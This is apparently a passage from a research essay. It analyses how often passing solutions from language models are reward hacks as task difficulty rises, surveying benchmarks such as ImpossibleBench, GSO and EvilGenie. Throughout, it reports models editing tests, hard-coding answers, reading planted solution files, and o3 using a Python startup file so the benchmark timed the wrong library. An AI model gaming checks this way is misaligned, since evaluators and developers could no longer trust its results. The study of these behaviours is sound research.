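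More sampling can lower the hack share if exploits are concentrated on easier problems. Suppose half the problems have weak tests, with h = 10% and s = 10%, while the other half are harder but have sound tests, with h = 0 and s = 1%. With one sample per problem, 48% of the passes are hacks. If the developer samples until every problem passes and keeps one pass from each, the share drops to 25%.

Apart from selection, a hack rate can also rise because agents become more likely to use an exploit from one attempt to the next. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and kept their memory between games. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again.

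Search methods that build on earlier attempts may have a similar effect. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, compares scores on visible and held-out tests. For the coding agent Codex, the gap was largest with a search method that keeps the candidate with the best visible score so far. The agent OpenCode showed the opposite pattern, so the evidence that this kind of search encourages hacking is mixed.

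The models in the older studies are also far weaker than current ones. GPT-4o was the strongest model that Stroebl and colleagues tested on HumanEval, and extra samples made little difference to its results because few of the tasks were hard for it. A newer model would need harder problems to show the effect, and these exist. Iyengar reports that of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were resolved by none of the 175 systems submitted to the benchmark, and 67 were resolved by fewer than 5% of them. These are single attempts by different systems, so they show that some problems are still hard, but not what share of late passes would be hacks.

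## Do models exploit more when problems get harder?

The tables so far are based on the assumption that a model exploits the check in 0.5% of samples, however hard the problem is. If models hack more often on problems they can't solve, hacks will make up most of the passing samples at a lower difficulty than the tables show. That point will come at a higher difficulty, or never, if exploits get harder along with the problems.

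### Three possible relationships

The exploit rate h may stay constant as problems get harder. This would fit an exploit that doesn't depend on the problem's content, such as interfering with the script that runs the tests.

Alternatively, a model may try to solve the problem honestly and hack only if it fails. Let g be the probability that a sample ends in a successful hack, given that the honest attempt failed. Honest attempts fail with probability 1 − s, so:

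h = g × (1 − s)

Substituting this into the formula for the hack share gives:

H = g(1 − s) / (g(1 − s) + s)

With g = 1%, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time has an exploit rate of 0.1% and a hack share of about 0.1%. On a problem that it solves 1% of the time, the exploit rate is 0.99% and the hack share is about 50%.

Exploits may also take skill. A model that does not understand a codebase well enough to fix a bug may not understand it well enough to fool the tests either. In the extreme case, h falls in proportion to s, and the hack share is the same on every problem.

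The next table compares the three relationships. Each gives h = 0.5% on a problem with s = 50%.

| Honest solve rate (s) | Hack share if h is constant | Hack share if hacks follow failure (g = 1%) | Hack share if h is proportional to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| 1% | 33% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 91% | 1% |

On hard problems, hacking after failure looks much like a constant exploit rate. Once s is below 10%, nearly every honest attempt fails, so h is already close to g and can hardly rise further. The difference matters most when someone measures h on easy problems and applies it to hard ones. At s = 90% they would measure h = 0.1% and predict a hack share of 9% at s = 1%, when the true share is 50%.

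Even under the skill explanation, the hack share rises unless the hack rate h falls at least as fast, proportionally, as the honest solve rate s. For example, if s falls from 10% to 1% and h halves from 0.5% to 0.25%, the hack share rises from about 5% to 20%.

### Making solvable tasks harder

The cleanest test is to make a task harder without changing its exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this with Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Each game has two planted exploits, a file containing the solution and a bug in the rules, and five levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, Wordle goes from six guesses to two, Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and the 15-puzzle from 5 shuffling moves to 50.

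Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each game ten times at each difficulty level, for a total of 750 plays. For most combinations of model and game, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Ten plays give only a rough estimate of any single rate. If the true rate is 50%, the observed rate will be at most 30% or at least 70% about a third of the time. The evidence is therefore the repeated rise across models and games rather than the gap between any two neighboring levels.

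*Hack-Verifiable Environments* counts a hack whenever an agent uses a planted exploit, even if the agent then loses the game, so these rates are not quite h. Reading the solution file reliably helped agents win, but exploiting some of the bugs did not. The prompt did not forbid looking through the files, so some agents may have thought it was allowed.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made a similar comparison using more realistic tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had a standard version and a hard version, with the same exploits available in both. The hard versions had 2–10 times as much data, more distracting files, tighter time and memory limits, and extra hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard versions and 23 on hard ones.

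| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 5.7 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% | 4.5 times |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 4.6 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 2.1 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 2.1 times |
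| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 1.8 times |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | 1.9 times |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 1.8 times |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 1.7 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 1.6 times |

Each model attempted 40 task instances, ten from each of four families, and 35 chains of up to seven linked steps. With samples this small, the rise from 0.0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance. But the rate rose for all 13 models, which would happen about once in 8,000 times if each rate were equally likely to rise or fall.

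These rates also differ from h because they include runs that used an exploit but failed the final grading. Even taken at face value, the increases are modest compared with the effect of a falling solve rate. Doubling h doubles the odds that a passing solution is a hack, while a fall in s from 50% to 1% multiplies those odds by fifty.

Thaman's chains suggest that uncertainty matters as well as effort. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps and jumped for chains of five. The fifth step is the first the agent cannot check itself, because the grader uses data the agent never sees.

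Exploit attempts can be common on benchmarks near the limit of what models can do, but without an easier version for comparison, these benchmarks cannot show whether exploits become more common as problems get harder. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild whole programs from scratch. Only 3% of solutions from the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests. When the researchers allowed internet access, a panel of model judges flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models tested. Most violations involved looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks, so these figures are rough.

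METR, an independent evaluator, had a related problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Throwing out the cheating attempts meant losing data from some of METR's most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Those are probably tasks near the limit of the model's ability, since tasks it always solves or always fails reveal little.

### Tasks with no honest solution

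ImpossibleBench covers the extreme case where tasks can't be solved honestly, so s = 0. If models hack only after failing to find an honest solution, h equals g, and the pass rate on these tasks measures g directly.

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of existing problems in two ways. The *one-off* version changes the expected output of a single test, so a function that checks for primes might have to report that 7 is not prime. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected output, so no consistent program can pass both.

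They made both versions of 349 real software issues from SWE-bench and 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. For the software issues, they ran the known correct solution and an empty patch against the altered tests, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. Agents could submit up to ten times. They could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them and to stop if the tests contradicted the specification.

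GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software issues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the programming puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

Among the eight models, stronger ones generally cheated more, which fits the idea that exploits take skill. However, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, even though they are more capable.

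Newer models do not follow a simple trend either. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three current Claude models on the impossible programming puzzles. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), the stronger Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%), and the small Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of these passes were on one-off versions. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that on another set of impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time and the older Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% of the time. When the models were instructed not to hack, these rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%. The two evaluations used different tasks and prompts, so models can be compared only within each evaluation.

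The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased in its cybersecurity tests. Every model attempted to cheat some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model in METR's software tasks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports. AISI attributes the differences between the models it tested largely to how developers train them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) raised gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate on the impossible puzzles from 3% to 38% by rewarding hacks during training.

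A fixed benchmark can also make newer models look more honest than they are. If models hack only when they fail to solve a problem honestly, and g stays at 1%, a model whose solve rate improves from 50% to 90% will hack a fifth as often on the same problems. On problems hard enough to bring its solve rate back to 50%, it would hack as often as before. Gabor and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, in which Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less.

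### Exploits that take effort

ImpossibleBench also provides evidence that h can fall with difficulty. On the impossible software issues, models cheated more when the original issue had been easier. The honest solve rate, s, was zero on all of these tasks, so it cannot explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the code even to cheat, which takes longer on a complicated issue.

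*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied the difficulty of the exploit in Wordle. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt gave the location of the solution file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among many other folders. Each model played 30 games at each level, and hack rates fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always used the file when the prompt gave its location and never used it otherwise.

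These results are compatible with the experiments that made solvable tasks harder, because those experiments left the exploits unchanged. In practice, a problem that is harder to solve honestly may also be harder to exploit. A large codebase makes both the honest solution and some exploits harder, whereas a difficult mathematical puzzle with a short test file may be just as easy to exploit as a simple one. The relationship between h and difficulty therefore depends on the check as well as the model.

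### Do hacks actually follow failure?

If h rises with difficulty, the cause could be that shortcuts save more work on hard tasks, rather than that models fail to solve them honestly. Thaman describes a run in which o3 had to extract records from a large log. The honest route took about eight tool calls, but o3 found a file with precomputed answers and copied them in two. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly, so it had hacked a problem it could solve.

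Repeated failure seems to increase cheating somewhat. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on conflicting software issues from 33% to 38%. This difference may understate the effect of failure, since agents can also run the tests and see them fail before submitting.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of failure inside models. They asked three models to write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and took the average difference between the models' internal activations on the two kinds of story. The stories contained no hacking. The researchers then measured how strongly this "going badly" pattern appeared while the models worked on coding tasks.

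In Qwen3.6-27B, the pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before a hack on an impossible software issue. Cheating runs differed from honest failures about five turns before the hack. In a separate experiment, suppressing the pattern reduced cheating on one impossible issue from 97% to 39%, while strengthening it on another raised cheating from 41% to 87%. This is evidence of a causal link, although these changes to the pattern were about ten times larger than its natural rise before a hack.

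The pattern did not predict hacking in every model. In GPT-OSS-20B it was equally strong in runs that hacked and runs that failed honestly, although suppressing it still reduced hacking from 18.7% to 4.0%. Evidence on solvable problems is also limited, and for Qwen it comes from a single programming problem with five hacks.

Ghosh's results point the other way. Half of the 55 cheats in that study came by the fourth turn, and in 16 of them the agent had not yet run a test. The number of consecutive failed tests predicted whether a run cheated about as well as a coin flip would. However, agents could read the tests and see at once that one was wrong, so they may have cheated because they expected to fail. A model working on a solvable problem would rarely have such clear warning.

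The formula h = g(1 − s) applies when the model hacks in cases where it would not have found an honest solution, even if it never tried to find one. It therefore covers a model that hacks because it correctly expects to fail, but not o3 copying the answers to a task that it could solve.

Some models may exploit right away in some samples and only after an honest attempt fails in others. Suppose a model exploits right away in 0.5% of samples, tries honestly in the rest, and exploits after 1% of its failed honest attempts. Its exploit rate is then about 0.6% on problems where 90% of honest attempts succeed, and about 1.5% on problems where only 1% do.

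The chance of a hack also rises with the number of tries within a sample. If an agent has a 1% chance of hacking after each failed submission, it has an almost 10% chance of hacking at least once over ten submissions on an impossible task. Longer runs on hard problems can therefore raise g even if the chance of hacking after each failure stays the same.

### Difficulty and impossibility

Cheating rates on impossible tasks may not apply to tasks that are merely hard. A model facing a contradictory test has an excuse that it lacks on a hard problem, because the test is wrong. Many of the cheats in ImpossibleBench correct the faulty test, which breaks the instructions but which Gabor and colleagues call "arguably desirable". In another case, Opus 4.1 wrote code that matched the altered test and justified it as a way to keep older software working. Such behavior may reflect confusion about what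 the user wants, and it is weak evidence of what the model would do when it cannot pass a correct test.

Impossible tasks can also understate hacking. Their contradictions can trigger instructions that would have no effect on a hard problem with sound tests, where the model has no flawed test to report. A stricter prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test cut its cheating on conflicting programming puzzles from 92% to 1%. Letting it hand the task to a human cut its cheating on conflicting software issues from 54% to 9%.

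The type of impossibility matters too. GPT-5 almost never cheated on the impossible LiveCodeBench puzzles when it had a full set of tools. But it hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems in EvilGenie, which also draws on LiveCodeBench. The tests for these problems can reject valid outputs. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong, though nine problems are too few to be sure.

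Models don't always hack most when a task has no honest solution. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its judges found hacking in 82.5% of cases on a task where the training and test data overlapped, but in only 16.3% on a task where the data contained nothing to learn. Part of the gap comes from the judging rules. Agents often read the test answers on the second task, but this counted as a hack only if the submitted solution used them.

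EvilGenie's other 145 problems allow a rough estimate of g on problems that are hard but solvable. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, failed to produce a legitimate correct solution in 84 cases, and in one of those it passed the visible tests by hard-coding answers. Codex, running GPT-5, did so in one of 33 such cases, and Gemini in none of 54. The total is two hacks in 171 cases, or about 1%. With so few hacks, the true value could easily be several times higher or lower. The estimate also excludes heuristic solutions, which passed the visible tests in six of Claude's 84 cases. Counting those as hacks would raise Claude's rate from about 1% to 8%.

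The hack share depends heavily on the evidence used to estimate g. On a problem with an honest solve rate of 1%, the hack share is 50% if g is 1%, 89% if g is 8%, and 98% if g is 48%, which is the share of one-off software issues in ImpossibleBench that Sonnet 4 passed.

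## What shares have been measured?

The measured share of passing samples that are hacks ranges from below 1% to more than half. Few studies publish this share. Most report hacks as a fraction of all samples, or count the tasks where a wrong solution can pass the tests. Calculating the share from such figures requires knowing how many samples passed and how many of those were hacks, for the same model and the same check.

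### Hacks on a code-optimization benchmark

Some of the highest exploit rates on solvable tasks come from GSO, a benchmark of 102 tasks in which a coding agent has to speed up part of a software library, such as NumPy or pandas. The patch must pass hidden correctness tests and reach at least 95% of the speedup that a human expert achieved. According to the GSO project page, the best model in the first evaluation, a Claude 4 model, succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GPT-4o succeeded on none.

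Shetty and Jain (2025), two of the benchmark's developers, noticed that more and more patches were earning their scores by cheating, and built an automatic detector. The detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a list of criteria, asks it several times whether the model's patch is a hack, and takes the majority answer. They tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand.

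On average, 30% of a model's attempts were hacks. About three in five of those hacks passed the correctness tests, making up 18% of all attempts. For reasoning models such as o3, the share of attempts that were test-passing hacks reached 30%.

Some of these cases are plain cheating. On one task, o3 added a file that Python runs at startup. The file hid the library under test, loaded a preinstalled copy of NumPy and attached faster functions to it, so the benchmark timed the wrong software. Other cases are closer to bad engineering. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code had to check whether a list of row numbers was an unbroken run, but it checked only the first, middle and last numbers. It returns wrong rows for some lists, but the tests didn't include any of them. This could be an honest mistake, so the 18% may include some false passes that aren't exploits.

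Hacks must make up at least 18% of the patches that passed the correctness tests, and would make up 36% if only half of all attempts passed. But correctness is a weak filter for an optimization task, because an agent that changed nothing would satisfy the GSO leaderboard's correctness-only setting. The honest patches that passed therefore include many that achieved little or no speedup.

Under the benchmark's actual rule, which also requires 95% of the expert's speedup, hacks fall to 1–5% of attempts, because most of the tricks are too crude to be that fast. The share of successes that are hacks depends on how often the model succeeds. Hacks make up 5–25% of successes if 20% of the model's attempts meet the rule, and 20–100% if only 5% do.

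One direct measurement falls within the first range. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that gives an agent timing data and test results after each patch. In one set of results, agents succeeded on 24.5% of GSO tasks, and on 20.6% after the researchers removed detected hacks, so 4 of the 25 successes (16%) were detected hacks. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, a similar benchmark of 100 tasks, the success rate fell from 49% to 46%, a hack share of 6%.

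The exploit rates on the two benchmarks are nearly the same, at 3.9% and 3%. The share is higher on GSO because honest successes are less than half as common there. The formula predicts this pattern, but with only seven hacks in total, the gap in shares could easily be due to chance.

The speed requirement on GSO probably lowers the hack share for stronger models. With the requirement, hacks drop from 18% of attempts to 1–5%, a reduction by a factor of about 4 to 18. If a model honestly meets the requirement on 20% of tasks, its honest passes drop by a factor of at most about 4.

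### Visible and hidden tests in competitive programming

*X-Coder* reports the lowest nonzero share, with a hacking pattern in one of the 566 solutions that passed the hidden tests. The researchers read four solutions to each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems and found a hacking pattern in 60 of the 700. Of those 60, 56 contained stored sample inputs and outputs, and the other four printed a constant or did something similarly crude. Of the 640 solutions without a hacking pattern, 565 passed the hidden tests.

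Hacks therefore made up 59 of the 134 rejected solutions, or 44%, which is consistent with the model hacking when it can't solve the problem. Many of these hacks would have passed weaker tests. If the only tests had been the samples that the model stored, and the 55 stored-answer programs rejected by the hidden tests had passed them, hacks would have been about 9% of passing solutions.

This audit's 81% pass rate is oddly high, since the *X-Coder* models score 56–63% on the same benchmark after reinforcement learning. The hack share would stay below 0.3% even at a 56% pass rate.

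Training can also reward hacks even when their share under a pass/fail filter is low. *X-Coder* gave rewards in proportion to the fraction of tests passed. A program that passed 2 of 20 tests using stored answers would have earned a tenth of the full reward, and the researchers saw occasional gaming for partial rewards late in training.

Gabor and colleagues let agents read and edit one set of tests but hid a second set, so the same solutions can be compared before and after a stricter filter. The next table combines the results for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. It uses the researchers' labels, which count hard-coded answers and edited tests as hacks but leave out heuristics.

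| Problems | Runs | Passed the visible tests | Hacks among them | Passed the withheld tests too | Hacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 hard problems with sound tests | 435 | 276 | 3 (1%) | 267 | 1 (0.4%) |
| 9 ambiguous problems | 27 | 13 | 8 (62%) | 8 | 3 (38%) |

On the 145 sound problems, the withheld tests removed nine programs: two with hard-coded answers, three heuristic solutions and four honest mistakes. A developer who labelled all nine as hacks would have been wrong about the four honest mistakes. One hack remained, a run in which Gemini edited the test script but also solved the problem, and it doesn't count as a hack under the strict definition. Three heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, also passed both sets of tests.

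The hack share is far higher on the ambiguous problems, where the tests can reject valid answers, but the lower honest solve rate explains little of the gap. Honest solutions passed in 61% of runs on the sound problems and 19% on the ambiguous ones, while the exploit rate rose from 0.7% to 30%. If the exploit rate had stayed at 0.7%, the hack share on the ambiguous problems would have been about 4% instead of 62%. The 62% figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 13 passes.

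The agents had ten minutes per problem. Gabor and colleagues note that more time might have increased hacking, since an agent may need a while to determine that it can't solve a problem, or reduced it, since an agent could replace an early hack with a real solution.

### False passes at each level of difficulty

The clearest measurements by difficulty count all false passes, not just hacks. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) generated new tests for programming-contest problems and compared them with the tests in two existing datasets, TACO and CodeContests. They sampled ten programs from each of three models for each of 1,253 problems. They checked whether each program was correct by submitting it to the contest site Codeforces or running the official tests from another contest site, AtCoder.

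The reported *precision* is the fraction of accepted programs that are correct. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of accepted programs that are incorrect, shown here for two of the models. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a Chinese programming site.

| Model | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 7% | 36% | 61% | 89% |
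| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 4% | 24% | 46% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HARDTESTGEN | 5% | 5% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 1% | 5% | 13% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 0.2% | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | HARDTESTGEN | 1% | 3% | 6% | 18% |

The false share rises with difficulty in nearly every comparison. The small Qwen model's passing programs are almost always correct on the easiest problems, but more than four in five are wrong on the hardest problems with the TACO tests. Stronger models have a lower false share on the same problems and tests, at 66% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen and 37% for GPT-4o. Programs written by people follow the same trend on a separate set of 800 problems, where the false share under the TACO tests rises from 4% to 38%.

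The new tests make a large difference on hard problems and almost none on easy ones. At level 4 and above, they cut the odds that a passing program is wrong to about a sixth for Qwen-7B, but only to about a third for GPT-4o.

The shares for the small model on the hardest problems are probably based on few correct programs. The tests accepted 90%, 95% or 100% of those correct programs, depending on the test set, and such round percentages suggest a small total.

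Few of these false passes are likely to be hacks. The models wrote ordinary contest solutions, and 30% of their wrong programs failed by exceeding the time limit. In one problem, the program must compute the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks up from each node separately is fast on random trees, which are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that forms one long chain. Random tests rarely contain such a chain, so the slow program passes.

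In 2022, the DeepMind team behind AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, manually checked one passing program for each of 50 problems that a model had solved. About 60% of the programs that passed the tests of APPS, an older problem set, were wrong. On CodeContests, 46% were unacceptable, mostly because they were too slow. Later work by He and colleagues still cites both figures as evidence that existing tests are weak. Taking one program per solved problem tends to raise the share of false passes, as it does in a training set.

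He et al. also tested how much the filter matters when a model trains on its own solutions. They drew five solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B and chose 4,989 problems where at least one solution passed their tests and at least one failed. They then built three training sets with one solution per problem, using a passing solution in the first, a failing one in the second, and a randomly picked one in the third.

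| Training set | Solved with one try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Passing solutions | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Failing solutions | 34.0% | 54.9% |

Training on passing solutions gave the best results of the three sets, but it still lowered the single-try score. Training only on failing solutions gave a slightly better single-try score than training on a random mixture. With 105 test problems, a difference of one or two points means little, so the experiment supports filtering in general but doesn't show how much harm a given share of wrong solutions does.

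The filter mattered more in reinforcement learning. The same team trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, one with the TACO tests and the other with the team's own tests. Within ten tries, the first solved 57.1% of the test problems and the second solved 64.8%.

### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A mathematics solution can pass a final-answer check even if its reasoning is invalid. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning by having people read solutions step by step. The study tested general Llama models and specialized Qwen mathematics models on competition problems from MATH, AIME and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. In the main comparisons, the model wrote 256 solutions per problem, and a separate reward model picked the best.

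For the largest Qwen model, the flawed share rose with the difficulty of the problem set, with a marked gap between the easier set and the harder ones. Specialization mattered more than size. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower flawed share than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

Drawing more samples raised accuracy, but the gap between the automatic score and the human score remained. The flawed share was much higher when a problem counted as solved if any solution reached the right answer, so the reward model did remove some flawed solutions. But even a perfect selector would gain less from extra samples than the automatic scores suggest, because many problems had no sound solution to select.

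These flaws are rarely clear hacks. One problem asked for the last digit of a huge tower of powers of 24. The model made an honest mistake by misreading the definition and using too short a tower, but its answer was still right because every even power of 24 ends in 6. In another case, Llama wrote headings for seven steps, calculated nothing under any of them and then gave the correct answer, 245. It may have remembered the answer from its training data. Whether that counts as exploiting the check depends on the definition and can't be determined from the text of the solution.

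Wang and colleagues also use a strict standard, counting a missing step as a flaw even when nothing in the solution is false. This may partly explain why their results differ from those of Brown and colleagues, who examined grade-school problems and found the reasoning sound in 11 of 12 cases.

### Tasks that accept a wrong patch

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* measured how often tests are weak by having Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches. At least one wrong patch passed the tests on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (about 29%) and on 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks built from real code (25%).

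The two figures reflect different amounts of effort by the attacker. On SWE-bench, it had three rounds and could learn from its failures. It broke 9 of the 49 tasks (18%) in the first round. On R2E-Gym, it had only one try per task. Both figures are lower limits, since a more persistent attacker might break more tasks.

The share of tasks that are exploitable is a poor predictor of the share of passing samples that are hacks. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks, 29% of which are exploitable. The first solves every task honestly half the time and hacks the exploitable ones in 0.5% of samples, so about 0.3% of its passing samples are hacks. The second solves every task honestly 1% of the time and hacks the exploitable ones in 20% of samples, so about 85% of its passing samples are hacks.

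The audit also checks whether ordinary submissions benefit from weak tests. Across 134 models and agents submitted to SWE-benchVerified, the success rate was 14 percentage points higher on the exploitable tasks than on the others, after adjusting for human developers' difficulty ratings. If a typical system solves 64% of the exploitable tasks and 50% of the others, and false passes account for the whole difference, then about 7% of all its passes are false.

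That estimate is rough at best. All 14 exploitable tasks come from two software projects, Django and Astropy, so the difference may partly reflect those projects rather than the tests. The published margin of error, about plus or minus 2 points, is too narrow because it was calculated as if the 134 systems were independent, although they all attempted the same 49 tasks.

A related project, SWE-ABS, measured wrong patches as a share of those that passed the tests, which is the right denominator. The audit reports that SWE-ABS strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 19.7% of the agent patches that had passed the old ones. This figure also mixes hacks with honest mistakes, and it would be too high if some of the new tests were faulty. That is a real risk with generated tests. When the audit used a language model to write tests that would block the wrong patches,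 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result also rejected the known correct solution.

### The estimates side by side

The next table puts the main estimates on a common scale. The first seven rows count hacks, as far as the researchers could identify them. The other rows count either false passes of every kind or flawed reasoning. A dash means no comparable honest solve rate is available.

| Source | Model and task | Filter | What counted | Honest solve rate | Share of passes |
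|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X-Coder* | Model after reinforcement learning, LiveCodeBench | Hidden tests | Stored or constant outputs | 81% | 0.2% |
| Gabor and colleagues | Three agents, 145 hard problems | Visible tests | Hard-coding, edited tests | 61% | 1% |
| Deng, Liu and colleagues | Coding agents, SWE-fficiency-Lite | Correctness and speed | Detected hacks | 46% | 6% |
| Deng, Liu and colleagues | Coding agents, GSO | Correctness and speed | Detected hacks | 21% | 16% |
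| Shetty and Jain | Average of recent models, GSO | Correctness only | Patches flagged by GPT-5 | – | At least 18% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B late in training, programming problems | Tests the model could define itself | Wrong solutions that passed only their own tests | 37% | 59% |
| Gabor and colleagues | Three agents, 9 ambiguous problems | Visible tests | Hard-coding, edited tests | 19% | 62% |
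| *Auditing Reward Hackability*, citing SWE-ABS | Agent patches, SWE-bench Verified | Original tests | Patches that stronger tests reject | – | 20% |
| Rao and colleagues | Mathematics problems | Final answer | Wrong or unsound solutions | – | 28–49% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o, hardest contest problems | TACO tests | Any wrong program | – | 37% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest contest problems | TACO tests | Any wrong program | – | 82% |
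| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-72B, three competition sets | Final answer, best of 256 | Flawed reasoning | – | Rises with difficulty |

Hacks can also be rare when a strong model generates solutions to easy problems. In *Countdown-Code*, they made up about 1.2% of the training solutions.

### Why the figures differ so much

In the six rows that have both a hack count and an honest solve rate, the honest solve rate ranges from 19% to 81%, a factor of about four. The exploit rate ranges from 0.14% of samples in *X-Coder* to 53% in the run by Li and colleagues, a factor of almost 400. The share of hacks therefore varies between these studies mostly because of how often exploits succeed, rather than how hard the problems are.

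Much of the variation in measured shares comes from how solutions were checked. The solutions in *X-Coder* stored sample answers, and hidden tests with other inputs catch this almost every time. On GSO, hidden tests are less effective against an agent that can change which software the benchmark runs. Li and colleagues let the model define the function that judged it, which made an exploit nearly as easy as writing one line of code.

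Training also affects the share. The model measured at 53% had already earned rewards through that loophole for many training steps. The agents in the other studies were mostly general-purpose products that had not seen the check before.

Definitions matter as well. Counting heuristic solutions as hacks would raise Claude Code's share on the 145 sound problems from 1.4% to 10%.

The effect of difficulty is clearest when a study holds other factors fixed. He and colleagues used the same models, tests and definition at every difficulty level, and the false share for the small Qwen model under the TACO tests went from 4% to 82%. No study in the table makes this comparison for hacks. The lowest average honest solve rate in the hack rows is 19%, so they also leave out the hardest cases. The formula predicts its most extreme shares at honest solve rates of 1% and below, where the only measurements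 are of false passes in general, not hacks specifically.

None of these studies plots the hack share against the honest solve rate for each problem. A benchmark average can't replace such a plot, because an overall share of 16% could mean that hacks make up 16% of the passes on every problem, or that they make up all of the passes on a few hard problems and none on the rest.

*SimHack* already provides some of the data for such a plot. Its 256 or 1,024 labelled samples per problem are enough to estimate both rates on individual problems. However, even 1,024 samples would contain only about one honest solution on a problem with a solve rate of 0.1%, so the hardest problems would need more samples or would have to be pooled.

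## What changes when data collection is aimed at hard problems?

Developers often want more training data on the hardest problems, where the formula predicts the largest hack shares. A model learns little from extra solutions to problems it already solves, so developers favor problems with low pass rates or give those problems more attempts. This practice, *difficulty-targeted collection*, changes which problems supply the passing samples and how many each one supplies.

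### Why hard problems go missing

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that an existing mathematics dataset, MetaMathQA, underrepresented hard problems. Its creators had sampled solutions from GPT-3.5 and kept those with the correct final answer. People had sorted the problems in the MATH training set into five levels of difficulty, and MetaMathQA contained no new solution for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest level. That level had more problems than any other but supplied only 10.5% of the sampled solutions.

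When every problem gets the same number of attempts, most accepted solutions almost inevitably come from easy problems. With 20 attempts per problem, an 80% pass rate yields an average of 16 accepted solutions per problem, while a 1% pass rate yields an average of one for every five problems.

More attempts can fill the gap. With over 100 samples per problem, the open model DeepSeekMath-7B-RL found the correct answer to about 90% of a set of 500 test problems. Tong and colleagues therefore let the number of attempts vary and fixed the number of accepted answers instead. They tried two rules:

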